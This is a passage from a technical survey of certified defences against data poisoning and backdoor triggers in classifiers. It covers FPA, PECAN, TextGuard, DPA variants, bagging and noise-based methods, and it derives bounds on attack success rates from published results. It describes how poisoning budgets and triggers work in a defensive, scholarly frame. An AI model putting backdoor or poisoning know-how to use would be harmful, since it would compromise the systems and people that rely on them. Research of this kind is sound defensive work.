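TextGuard groups words by identity because the same word can appear anywhere in a text. Features in an image or a table have fixed positions, so a defence can divide them by position. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this in feature partition aggregation (FPA), which they describe as the transpose of DPA. If the training set is a table with one row per example and one column per feature, DPA divides the rows and FPA divides the columns. Each base model in FPA is trained on only its own columns of every training example, and it uses only those columns of the test input.

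Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network of sensors, each of which supplies one column. An attacker who controls a single sensor can alter every row of the training data and every test input. DPA and PECAN offer no useful guarantee here, because every training example may have changed. In FPA, the attacker can affect only one base model.

The certified radius of FPA is a number of features, calculated from the votes with the same formula as in DPA. Let *F*<sub>train</sub> be the set of features that the attacker altered in at least one training example, and *F*<sub>test</sub> the set of features altered in the test input. The answer stays the same if

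$$|F_{\text{train}} \cup F_{\text{test}}| \le r$$

Each altered feature affects at most one base model, and a feature altered in both training and testing affects the same one, so it counts only once. If 100 base models cast 70 votes for one class, 20 for another and 10 for a third, the certified radius is 25 pixels. A one-pixel trigger counts as one of these 25, whether the attacker plants it in ten training images or in all 60,000.

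A small radius can therefore cover many altered values. On CIFAR-10, FPA guaranteed 41% of test predictions against attacks on any 25 pixel positions. Across the 50,000 training images, such an attack could alter 1.25 million pixels.

Triggers that move around are much harder to certify against, because every pixel position the attacker uses counts towards the radius. Zhang and colleagues placed patches of four by four pixels at nine locations in MNIST images. If the patches do not overlap, they cover 144 pixel positions. A radius of 144 requires at least 288 base models that all agree, and with 784 pixels per image, each model would see fewer than three pixels on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that FPA cannot defend against triggers that change position. The theorem still applies to these triggers, but the guarantee soon becomes useless as the number of positions grows.

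The defender can choose how to divide the features. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend, in the 2024 conference version of their paper, assigning pixels to the base models in turn, so that each model receives a sparse sample of pixels from across the image. Compared with random assignment, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST.

### Adding protection against false labels

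The basic version of FPA assumes that all training labels are correct. Each base model uses the labels of all the examples, so one false label could in the worst case change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also describe a version in which each base model trains only on its own subset of the examples and sees only its own subset of their features. The radius then applies to the total number of altered features and false labels, but each base model has even less information to learn from.

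This version has the additional condition that the rule assigning examples to base models uses only information the attacker cannot change, such as the row number in a table with a fixed set of rows. Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the rule to depend on an example's features and label. But an attacker who controls one feature can alter it in every example, which could move examples between all the base models and change all their votes. A false label could also move an example between base models and so affect two votes instead of one.

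### Comparing the three defences

| Defence | Triggers covered | Changes to the training data covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECAN | Any trigger in a set chosen by the defender | Up to *r* insertions or deletions of examples, with any content and labels | Attacks that change many examples |
| TextGuard | A limited number of different words, inserted anywhere, and any reordering of the text | The same kinds of alteration, in any number of texts | The effect of false labels; added or deleted texts |
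| FPA, basic version | Any alteration of a limited number of features | Any alteration of a limited number of features, in any number of examples; features altered in training or testing share one limit | False labels; added or deleted examples |

The radii are not comparable, because PECAN counts examples, TextGuard counts words and FPA counts features. Pei and colleagues consider an attacker who uses one trigger word to poison 1% of a training set of 5,823 texts, or about 58 texts. They calculate that DPA would need at least 116 base models to cover this attack. This assumes that each altered text stays in the same part of the data. If altered texts can move between parts, each counts as two changes and the minimum doubles to 232. TextGuard can cover the one-word trigger with three base models, ignoring the effect of any false labels. But its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds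 a single new text with a false label, which PECAN counts as only one change.

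## From certified predictions to a limit on attack success rate

Each certificate described so far covers one prediction, while the attack success rate is measured over a set of inputs. Counting the certified predictions in that set gives an upper limit on the success rate of every attack within the stated poisoning budget and trigger set.

### The derivation

As before, let *E* be the set of eligible inputs. An input is certified if the ensemble trained on the clean data classifies it correctly and a certificate covers both the poisoning budget and the trigger set. Let *q* be the fraction of inputs in *E* that are certified.

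An attack within these limits consists of a poisoned training set *D′* and a triggered version *x′* of each input *x*, whose true label is *y*. The limit then follows in three steps:

1. For every certified input, the certificate guarantees that *g*(*D′*, *x′*) = *g*(*D*, *x*) = *y*.
2. The ensemble still gives the correct answer, so the attack fails on this input, whether the attacker wanted a particular wrong label or any error.
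3. The attack can therefore succeed only on the remaining inputs, which make up a share 1 − *q* of *E*.

For every attack *a* within the limits,

$$\text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; 1 - q$$

The right-hand side, which is the same for every attack, is the certified attack success rate.

The derivation counts every uncertified input as a successful attack, including inputs that the ensemble misclassifies without any attack. It also requires certificates that still hold when the trigger is added to the input, such as PECAN's. The same steps limit only the errors on unaltered images if they use DPA radii computed on those images.

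### Working out the limit from published results

"Certified attack success rate" is not an established term. Papers usually report certified accuracy, and readers have to work out the limit on attack success themselves. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) come close to using the term in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They note that an attack's success rate is limited by an upper bound on the share of predictions that the attacker can push outside a set of acceptable answers. They then define certified accuracy as a lower bound on the share that the attacker can't push outside the set, and their graphs for classifiers show accuracies.

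If a paper gives certified accuracy for the eligible inputs alone, the limit is 100% minus that figure. Many papers give it for the whole test set, which includes the attacker's target class. In the worst case, all the uncertified inputs are eligible. If the certified accuracy over the whole test set is *c* and a share *e* of the inputs is eligible, the limit is therefore (1 − *c*)/*e*. For example, if an attacker wants the answer "0" and 10% of the test set is zeros, a certified accuracy of 60% gives a limit of 40/90, or about 44%.

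The figure may also cover only certain triggers. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) define certified accuracy as the lowest accuracy that any allowed poisoning can produce. For backdoor attacks, they calculate it on test images that already carry a trigger, which in their experiments is always a white square in the bottom right corner. The resulting limit therefore holds for any poisoning within the budget, but only for that trigger.

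### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a defender has 1,000 test images of digits other than 0, a poisoning budget of 10 changes and a trigger set that allows changes to any three pixels. The images fall into three groups:

- The ensemble classifies 620 correctly, with certificates that cover the budget and the trigger set.
- It classifies another 230 correctly, but without a sufficient certificate.
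- It misclassifies the other 150.

The share *q* is 62%, so the certified attack success rate is 38%. No attack within the limits can succeed on more than 380 of these images.

The 38% is an upper limit that the defender can calculate without running an attack. A real attack might succeed on only 2% of the images, since many of the 230 uncertified images may be safe in practice and the 150 misclassified ones may never be classified as "0". The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who makes 11 changes or alters a fourth pixel, who could in principle succeed on every image. An attack within the limits has no chance of succeeding on the 620 certified images, and the certificates provide no information about the other 380, so the 38% should not be read as each image's chance of falling to an attack.

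The choice of denominator can invalidate the calculation. A defender might leave out the 150 misclassified images and report a limit of 230/850, or 27%, which is correct for the 850 images that the clean ensemble classifies correctly. But *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts the images that the *backdoored* model classifies correctly before the attacker adds the trigger, and these could include some of the 150. Under that definition the valid limit is still 38%, provided the trigger set includes the unaltered image. The poisoned ensemble then classifies the 620 certified images correctly without the trigger, so they always stay in the denominator. At worst, the denominator also includes the other 380 images and the attack succeeds on all of them, which gives 380/1,000.

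The example assumes that the defender trains on clean data and wants a limit on the success rate of future attacks. If the data may already be poisoned, the defender can instead calculate a limit on the success rate of triggers against the ensemble they already have. The training data no longer change, so a PECAN radius of 0 is enough. The limit is the share of trusted, correctly labelled test images that the ensemble either misclassifies or cannot certify against the trigger set. This limit holds however many examples the attacker poisoned.

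### New inputs from the same source

The 38% applies to the 1,000 images in the test set. Another 1,000 images from the same source might include fewer certified ones, so a limit for future images needs a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, provides one. If *p* is the share of certified inputs among all eligible inputs from the source and *n* is the size of the test set, then with at least 95% confidence

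$$p \;\ge\; q - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

The 20 is 1 divided by the 5% chance of error. For *n* = 1,000, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so *p* is at least 58.1% and the limit rises to about 42%. With 10,000 test images, the margin would be 1.2 points. An exact binomial calculation is slightly tighter and gives a limit of about 41% for the 1,000 images.

One margin of sampling error covers all attacks, because whether an input is certified does not depend on the attack. A measured attack success rate also has a sampling error, but correcting for it only shows how the same attack would perform on new inputs.

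The margin is valid only if the defender draws the test images independently from the same source as the future inputs, and fixes the ensemble, the budget and the trigger set without looking at these images. Trying 20 ensembles on the same test set and reporting the best would make the stated confidence too high.

The limit is also an average over the source, so it does not hold for an attacker who chooses the inputs. Someone who can test images in advance could submit only uncertified ones and might succeed with all of them.

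### When the attacker needs one particular label

Certified accuracy counts any error as a success for the attacker, even if the attacker needs a particular one. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each input a "safe set" of acceptable answers. In its example, a driving system is allowed to mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse. For an attack with a target label, the safe set contains every label except the target.

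In a partitioned ensemble, what counts is then the winner's lead over the target label. Let *c* be the ensemble's answer, *t* the target label, and *n<sub>c</sub>* and *n<sub>t</sub>* their votes. In plain voting, the ensemble cannot answer *t* after

$$r_t = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_t - [t < c]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes or fewer, because *c* would still beat *t*. In PECAN, the defender uses the certified votes and also subtracts the number of abstaining base models before dividing by two.

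With 70 votes for "3", 20 for "5" and 10 for "8", the general radius is 25, but an attacker who needs an "8" cannot succeed with 30 changes. The difference can be much larger when the top two labels are close. With 40 votes for "3", 38 for "5" and 22 for "8", two changes can produce a "5", so the general radius is only 1. The lead of "3" over "8" gives a radius of 9 for an attacker who needs an "8". That attacker actually needs at least 12 changes, which could turn the votes into 33, 33 and 34, because "8" must overtake "5" as well as "3".

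Images that the ensemble misclassifies can now lower the limit too. If it classifies a 7 as a "1" with a large enough lead over "0", the attacker still cannot get a "0". Suppose that in the earlier example a sufficient lead over "0" protects 80 of the 230 uncertified images and 90 of the 150 misclassified ones, in addition to the 620 certified ones. The limit for the target "0" is then 210/1,000, or 21%.

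A defender who does not know the target has to calculate the limit for each label and take the largest. If the attacker can choose a different target for each image, the general limit of 38% applies. With only two classes, every error produces the target label, so the two limits are the same.

### How to count abstentions

So far the ensemble has always given an answer. Now suppose it abstains whenever the radius for the image it receives is smaller than the budget of 10 changes. By PECAN's theorem, if the attacker stays within the limits, the ensemble can then give wrong answers only on the 150 images that the clean ensemble already misclassifies.

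The attacker can still cause abstentions. An image with a radius of 12 before the attack may have a radius of only 2 after ten changes, and the ensemble then abstains even though its prediction is correct. For plain voting on an unaltered image, only an initial radius of at least 20, twice the budget, guarantees an answer. A trigger makes an answer harder to guarantee, because the defender must then obtain the certificates for the triggered image.

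Suppose the ensemble is certain to answer 480 of the 1,000 images correctly under every attack within the limits. The limit now depends heavily on what counts as a success:

| Can the ensemble abstain? | What counts as a success for the attacker | Images at risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A wrong answer | 380 | 38% |
| Yes | A wrong answer that the clean ensemble would not have given | 0 | 0% |
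| Yes | Any wrong answer | 150 | 15% |
| Yes | A wrong answer or an abstention | 520 | 52% |

The 0% and 52% figures are for the same defence. If abstentions count as successful attacks, an ensemble that abstains can have a worse limit than one that always answers, because it also withholds many correct answers.

### One poisoned dataset for all inputs

Adding up individual certificates gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Each certificate is based on the worst poisoned dataset for one test input, and these datasets may all be different. A real attacker has to choose one dataset, and the changes that overturn one prediction may not affect another. A collective certificate accounts for the attacker having to use the same dataset against every test input.

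Consider an ensemble of five base models, two test inputs and a budget of one change. Ties go to the correct label.

- On the first input, models 1 and 2 vote for the correct label. Models 3, 4 and 5 vote for three different wrong labels.
- On the second input, models 4 and 5 vote for the correct label. Models 1, 2 and 3 vote for three different wrong labels.

On each input the correct label wins by two votes to one. The lead is a single vote, so both predictions have a radius of 0 and neither has a certificate for one change. The individual certificates therefore give a limit of 100%. But one change affects only one base model:

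| Model that the attacker controls | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Can become wrong | Stays correct |
| 3 | Stays correct | Stays correct |
| 4 or 5 | Stays correct | Can become wrong |

If the attacker controls model 1, they can change its vote on the first input from the correct label to a wrong one, which then wins by two votes to one. On the second input, model 1 already voted for a wrong label. The attacker can change that vote to another wrong label and create a tie at two votes each, but the correct label wins the tie.

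The attacker can overturn either prediction but not both, so the collective limit is 50%. At least one prediction is certain to survive, though the certificate does not identify which. With two changes, the attacker could control models 1 and 4 and overturn both predictions, and the limit would return to 100%.

A collective limit holds only if the same poisoned dataset is used for all the inputs. If the defender retrains the ensemble every week and the attacker can poison each week's data differently, the limit applies to each week's inputs separately.

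The sampling margin for new inputs stays the same because the collective certificate's bound on the test set holds for every poisoned dataset within the budget, including the one that would do the most damage across all future inputs.

### Calculating a collective certificate

For partitioned ensembles, *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for the worst dataset into an optimisation problem. Each part of the data gets a variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes that part and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the poisoning budget. The solution is the choice of parts that overturns the most correct predictions, assuming that the affected base models vote in the most damaging way on each input. If the ensemble classifies *K* of *N* inputs correctly and the attacker can overturn at most *M* of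 these predictions, the certified accuracy is (*K* − *M*)/*N*.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. With 50 parts and a budget of 10 changes, there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 parts. Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into small groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the results. The total is still a valid limit because it allows the attacker a different dataset for each group, which can only overstate the damage. With one input per group, this is the same as certifying each input separately.

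Their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 parts give these limits on the error rate:

| Poisoning budget | Individual certificates | Whole test set at once | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 changes | 41.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% |
| 10 changes | 53.0% | 51.5% | 48.9% |

Solving the whole problem at once would give the lowest limit if the solver had enough time. With about two seconds allowed per test input, it ran out of time and returned a looser bound than solving in small groups did. The limits cover poisoning but not triggers, because the test images are unaltered. The same method could work with PECAN if the program counted only certified votes for the winner and always gave the abstaining models' votes to the strongest rival.

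Collective certification tends to help less as the attacker's budget grows. Using 20 base models on Bank, a dataset with two classes, Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the number of correct predictions at risk by 18.5% for one change, but by only 1.5% for five. They explain that a larger budget allows many more combinations, so the attacker is more likely to find one that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions together.

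*Deep Partition Aggregation* had offered only individual certificates, and Jia and colleagues considered joint ones hard to obtain for such ensembles. They obtained them for a much simpler classifier, radius nearest neighbours, in which every training example within a fixed distance of the test input votes for its own label. Suppose an attacker may replace ten training examples, and the classifier reads three test images as "3", "5" and "8", with leads of 14, 16 and 17 votes. Ties go to the rival label. The argument runs as follows:

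1. In the worst case, the ten new examples lie close to all three images and add ten votes to the strongest rival of each. The leads fall to 4, 6 and 7.
2. To overturn the predictions, the attacker must also remove 4 examples labelled "3", 6 labelled "5" and 7 labelled "8".
3. An example has only one label, so each removal lowers the winner's votes on only one of the images. The attacker would need 17 removals but has ten, which are enough for two images at most.

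At least one of the three predictions is therefore certain to survive, although none is certified individually. The argument requires a group of images with different predicted labels. It also fails for the more familiar *k* nearest neighbours method, because adding an example can push an existing one out of the neighbourhood. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours by 15.1%.

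TextGuard's collective certificate does cover triggers. Pei and colleagues try every set of word groups that the trigger could affect and keep the lowest certified accuracy. With seven groups and a trigger of three words, there are only 35 sets to check. Their figures for a dataset of toxic and ordinary messages, in which the attacker wants ordinary messages labelled toxic and does not use false labels, give these limits:

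| Words in the trigger | Limit from individual certificates | Limit from the collective certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 66.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 84.7% |

With two classes, these limits also apply to the target label. The limit for a three-word trigger still allows an attack success rate of almost 85%, so collective certification improves the guarantee but does not make it strong.

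Other papers apply the same principle. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) defines a certified accuracy as the minimum over all sets of poisoned parts that the budget allows. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) requires the attacker to choose one set of false labels for all test inputs. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) studies classifiers that learn a task from a few labelled examples. It tries every way of dividing the poisoning budget among the classes and reports the one that puts the most predictions at risk.

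### A limit without partitioning

A defender can also limit the backdoor success rate of a single network. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) calculate a range for each of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together the ranges contain every network that training on an allowed poisoned dataset could produce.

1. Before training, the starting value of each parameter is known, so its range is a single point.
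2. At each training step, the method calculates the lowest and highest adjustment that the attacker could cause to each parameter, and widens the ranges accordingly.
3. After training, it follows the parameter ranges and the trigger set through the network together. This gives a range of possible scores for each label.
4. If no label outside the safe set can come first, every attack within the limits fails on that input. The share of the other inputs is the limit on the backdoor success rate.

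Suppose a training step averages the adjustments from 100 examples, and the method limits each adjustment to between −1 and 1. One poisoned example can then shift the average by at most 2/100. With a learning rate of 0.1, which scales each step, that example can shift the parameter by at most 0.002. The range of possible parameter values grows faster in later steps, because the clean examples' adjustments also depend on parameters that the attacker may already have shifted. The limit is necessary if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, since a single one could otherwise cause an unlimited adjustment.

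The budget here is the number of poisoned examples per batch (the group of examples used in one training step), not per dataset. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and doesn't change the network. Sosnin and colleagues claim that their approach can handle backdoor attacks while partitioning cannot. The claim about partitioning is true of DPA but not of PECAN, which Zhang and colleagues had published a year earlier.

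The disadvantage is that the ranges are often very wide, because the method assumes that every parameter takes its worst value at the same time, which no real attack could achieve. Useful limits therefore often require large batches or short training, and the limits are weaker for problems with more than two classes. In a comparison on MNIST with false labels, the method never gave a better guarantee than DPA, but it was much faster. Sosnin and colleagues put the calculation at a few seconds in their 2025 paper, compared with about 20 hours for an ensemble of 3,000 networks.

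The later paper also shows how much of the looseness comes from the ranges. The researchers trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label, so they could try every possible attack. An exact calculation gave ranges whose ends real attacks could reach, and the certified region came close to the truly safe one. The fast method's ranges were about 22 times as wide in total. But the exact calculation took 54 minutes, while the fast method took about two seconds, and the model was far smaller than any practical network.

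In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues tested the method against backdoors on eye scans, which a network sorts into normal and abnormal. They trained only the last layer on data that might be poisoned, and allowed the trigger to change every pixel slightly. With a maximum change of 0.009 per pixel, the certified accuracy on triggered scans fell below 50% even without any poisoning, so the limit on the attack success rate was already above 50%. They note that tighter methods for certifying the trained network against triggers could lower this limit.

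## Stronger certificates and how much poisoning they cover on benchmarks

To compare certified defences, researchers train each ensemble on a standard dataset, compute the radius of every test image and report the certified accuracy for a range of poisoning budgets. They do not need to run attacks, because the certificates cover every attack within the budget. The first results, from 2020, were strong on handwritten digits and weak on photographs. Later methods obtain stronger certificates from the same data, mostly by calculating more precisely how much damage each change can do.

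### The 2020 baseline

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. They summarised each test by the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

On MNIST, with 3,000 parts, this number was 509, which is 0.85% of the 60,000 training images and covers 254 replaced images. On CIFAR-10, with 50 parts, it was 9, which is 0.018% of the 50,000 training images and covers only four replacements. On the traffic signs, also with 50 parts, it was 20, or 0.051% of 39,209 images. An attacker may poison only one class, and the changes are a larger share of that class than of the whole training set. Twenty changes are about 2% of an average traffic-sign class, and nine changes are 0.18% of a CIFAR-10 class.

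Ensembles with these guarantees are less accurate because each base model learns from so little data. The MNIST ensemble classified 93.4% of the test images correctly, while the single network in *BadNets* reached 99.5%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble reached 70.2%. The variant of DPA for label attacks reached 90.9% with the same 50 parts, because its base models share features learned from all the images. The general version therefore loses at least 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, the general version reached 89.2% and the label-attack variant 97.1%, so the loss is at least 7.9 points.

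CIFAR-10 is much harder to certify than MNIST because its base models are less accurate. A base model trained on 50 MNIST images classifies 77% of the digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, base models are 56% accurate when trained on 1,000 photographs and 23% accurate when trained on 50. An ensemble of 1,000 models trained on 50 photographs each misclassifies more than half of the test images, so its certified accuracy is below 50% at every poisoning budget.

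Adding parts can still raise certified accuracy against larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10 changes, certified accuracy is 46.4% with 50 parts and 44.3% with 250. With a budget of 20, it is 19.4% with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250. The defender therefore has to choose the number of parts for a particular budget.

Certificates are much larger when they cover only false labels. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against 645 relabelled training images on MNIST, 392 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on the traffic signs. An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 175 on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, a specialised version of DPA had a certified accuracy of 95.5% against an attacker who relabelled 5,952 of the 13,007 training images.

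### Finite Aggregation: overlapping training sets

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, keeps DPA's majority vote but lets the training sets overlap. The defender chooses a number *k*, as in DPA, and a second number *d*:

1. A hash function splits the training data into *k* × *d* small parts.
2. A fixed rule copies each small part into *d* different training sets. There are *k* × *d* of these sets, and each combines *d* small parts, so it holds about 1/*k* of the data, as in DPA.
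3. The defender trains a base model on each set, and all the models vote.

One change to the data affects one small part, and through it *d* of the *k* × *d* base models, so the attacker controls the same share of the votes as in DPA. The advantage is that the defender knows which votes the attacker can change together, and some of those votes would help the attacker little.

Let *c* be the winning label and *j* a rival. As in DPA, a switch to *j* narrows the lead by two votes if the base model voted for *c* and by one if it voted for a third label. A model that already voted for *j* cannot narrow it at all. Adding up these numbers for the *d* models that use part *b* gives the most damage, *w<sub>b</sub>*, that a change to this part can do. If *B<sub>r</sub>* is the set of the *r* parts with the largest *w<sub>b</sub>*, then *r* changes cannot make *j* win as long as

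$$\sum_{b \in B_r} w_b \;\le\; n_c - n_j - [j < c]$$

The certified radius is the largest *r* for which this holds against every rival.

In the earlier ensemble of 100 models, "3" had 70 votes, "5" had 20 and "8" had 10. If Finite Aggregation with *d* = 10 produces the same proportions, "3" leads "5" by 500 votes among its 1,000 models. If the ten models that each change reaches had all voted "3", a change could narrow the lead by 20, and the radius would be 25, as in DPA. If every group of ten instead had seven votes for "3", two for "5" and one for "8", a change could narrow the lead by only 15, and the radius would be 33. Real groups vary, and the proof assumes that the attacker picks the worst ones, so the radius lies between 25 and 33.

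On CIFAR-10, with *k* = 50 and up to 10 changes to the training data, Wang, Levine and Feizi raised the certified accuracy from 46.4% to 50.3%. On MNIST, with *k* = 1,200 and up to 300 changes, it rose from 77.1% to 80.2%. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, because each base model trains on as much data as before. Both results used *d* = 32, so the defender had to train 32 times as many networks, or 38,400 for MNIST.

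The gain almost disappears for large budgets. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 changes, it was only 0.6 percentage points. With 50 parts, a prediction that DPA can certify against 20 changes has a lead of at least 40 votes. When the base models agree that strongly, most groups of models are nearly unanimous too, so the more careful count adds little.

### Run-Off Election: a second vote

In DPA, a base model that votes for neither of the top two labels adds nothing to the winner's lead. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these models by holding a second vote. Each base model scores every label and first votes for the one with the highest score. It then votes again for whichever of the first round's top two labels it scores higher.

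Take the earlier example in which "3" has 40 votes, "5" has 38 and "8" has 22, so that the radius under plain voting is 1. In the run-off, the 22 models that voted "8" must choose between "3" and "5". If 16 of them prefer "3" and 6 prefer "5", then "3" wins by 56 votes to 44. The attacker now has three ways to change the answer:

- **Reverse the second vote.** Seven models must switch from "3" to "5". Six would produce a tie, which "3" wins.
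- **Eliminate "3" in the first vote.** Both "5" and "8" must overtake it. This takes ten changes, nine that turn votes for "3" into votes for "8" and one that turns a vote for "3" into a vote for "5".
- **Get "8" into the second vote instead of "5".** This takes nine changes, and "8" must then also beat "3".

The way that takes the fewest changes needs seven, so the radius rises from 1 to 6. The third way is the least obvious because the attacker weakens the runner-up in the first vote, not the winner. A certificate that left it out could be too large.

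The run-off needs no additional training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy from 19.0% to 23.2% on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts and a budget of 40 changes, and from 32.4% to 37.2% on MNIST with a budget of 500. Rezaei and colleagues also trained DPA 16 times on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, and the certified accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points, so random variation does not explain gains of this size.

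For large budgets, the run-off can match or beat Finite Aggregation with far less computation. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a budget of 15 changes, both reached 36.0% certified accuracy, although Finite Aggregation used 32 times as many networks. With 250 parts, training on one graphics processor took about 3 hours for the run-off and 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. For very small budgets, the run-off can slightly reduce certified accuracy, because a network's preference between two labels it did not choose is less reliable than its first choice.

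### Several networks for each part

Rezaei and colleagues also tested an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several networks on each part of the data, with different random seeds, and average their scores to produce a single vote. One change to the training data still affects only one vote, so the DPA proof applies unchanged. Averaging removes some of the randomness of training and makes each vote more accurate.

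With 16 networks per part, this raised DPA's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.4% to 50.9% for 50 parts and a budget of 10. Adding the run-off raised it to 52.7%. Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks reached 48.9%. But with 250 parts and a budget of 20, Finite Aggregation with a run-off did better, at 40.7% against 39.5%.

The largest gain in the paper is harder to accept. With 32 networks per part, 50 parts and a budget of 20, averaging and the run-off together certified 47.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 27.7 points more than Finite Aggregation. The run-off added 0.7 of these points. About 21 came from doubling the number of networks per part from 16 to 32, which raised the certified accuracy without the run-off from 26.0% to 47.0%. On the traffic signs, with 50 parts and a budget of 22, the same doubling added 0.3 points. Nothing in the method explains why averaging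 32 networks should help so much more on CIFAR-10. Until someone reproduces the result, the figures for 16 networks are a safer guide.

### Bagging: random subsets

Bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, trains each base model on a random sample of the training data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also limits the effect of poisoning. Suppose each base model trains on *s* examples drawn at random from *n*, and the same example may come up more than once. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that a model trained this way outputs the winning label, and *p<sub>j</sub>* the probability that it outputs a rival. If the attacker replaces *r* examples, the answer stays the same as long as, for every rival,

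$$p_c - p_j \;>\; 2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{s}\right)$$

apart from a tiny correction for rounding. The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that a random sample contains at least one replaced example. As in DPA, the proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, and the factor of two allows for votes that move from the winner to the rival.

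On MNIST, if each model trains on a sample of 100 images, 100 replaced images would appear in the training samples of about 15% of the models, so the winning class needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test images against such an attack.

This figure isn't directly comparable with DPA's, because Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change, while DPA counts it as two. With 1,200 parts, DPA certifies 86.5% of the test images against 100 replacements. Against 100 insertions, it certifies 92.1%, slightly more than bagging. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Levine and Feizi report that DPA certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while methods that use random subsets certify less than 40% and 25%. They add that the random methods cover a somewhat more general kind of attack.

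The certificates for bagging are probabilistic. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates each label's probability from their votes. Jia and colleagues set the margins of error so that the chance of any wrong certificate among the 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. Each additional test image adds to the chance of a wrong certificate, so a service that classifies new images indefinitely must eventually train new models, whereas DPA and Finite Aggregation can use the same models forever. However, bagging does not require repeatable training, and Jia and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

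### EnsembleCert: how many false labels each model withstands

The methods above all assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a base model. EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues published in April 2026, drops this assumption for attacks that change only labels:

1. For each base model and each label, the defender calculates how many training labels the attacker must change to make the model output that label.
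2. An optimisation program finds the cheapest set of votes to switch so that a rival overtakes the winner.
3. The radius is one less than the cost of that set.

The gain depends on how many base models are easy to control. In the earlier ensemble with 70 votes for "3", 20 for "5" and 10 for "8", the attacker has to switch 26 votes from "3" to "5". If 10 of the models that voted "3" switch after one false label and all the other models need ten, the attacker must change 10 + 16 × 10 = 170 labels, so the radius is 169 instead of 25. But if 26 of the models that voted "3" switch after one false label, the radius is still 25, however robust the others are.

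The first step is usually difficult, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues make it manageable by using infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, such a network's prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example's label determines whether it counts for or against the answer. The attacker does best by changing the labels that contribute most to the answer until the sum changes sign. If the sum is 6 and no example contributes more than 1, the attacker needs at least four false labels, because each one lowers the sum by at most 2. With more classes, the calculation gives close upper and lower bounds.

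Surprisingly, splitting the data into fewer parts can give larger certificates. It did so in the CIFAR-10 results described earlier and on MNIST, where the median radius was 356 false labels with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200. In some tests, not splitting the data at all worked best. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, a single model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had reached zero.

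This does not show that splitting the data is a mistake in general, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 medians come from strongly regularised models. With very weak regularisation, more parts led to larger certificates. The median radius on CIFAR-10 with 10 parts was 219, well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported in 2020, even though both used the same pretrained features and the newer median leaves out misclassified images. EnsembleCert improves the certificate for a given ensemble, but the choice of base model can matter more.

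### Certificates that include triggers

None of the certificates so far in this section allows for a trigger in the test input. PECAN covers triggers by combining DPA with evasion certificates. The main alternative is to add random noise to the data, which hides small changes among many random ones.

RAB, which Weber and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains each network on a noisy copy of the whole dataset. Its certificate holds only while the total size of the alterations across all the training images stays within a limit. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate RAB reported on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s covered a distortion of only two pixels over the whole training set. Even a small patch on a few images would exceed this. Levine and Feizi also note that RAB does not cover false labels.

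*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random noise. For each base model, it draws a random sample of the training data and gives every feature in the sample a small chance of changing to another value. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input, and can also change training labels at random. The certificate covers an attacker who alters a limited number of features in each poisoned example and in the test input.

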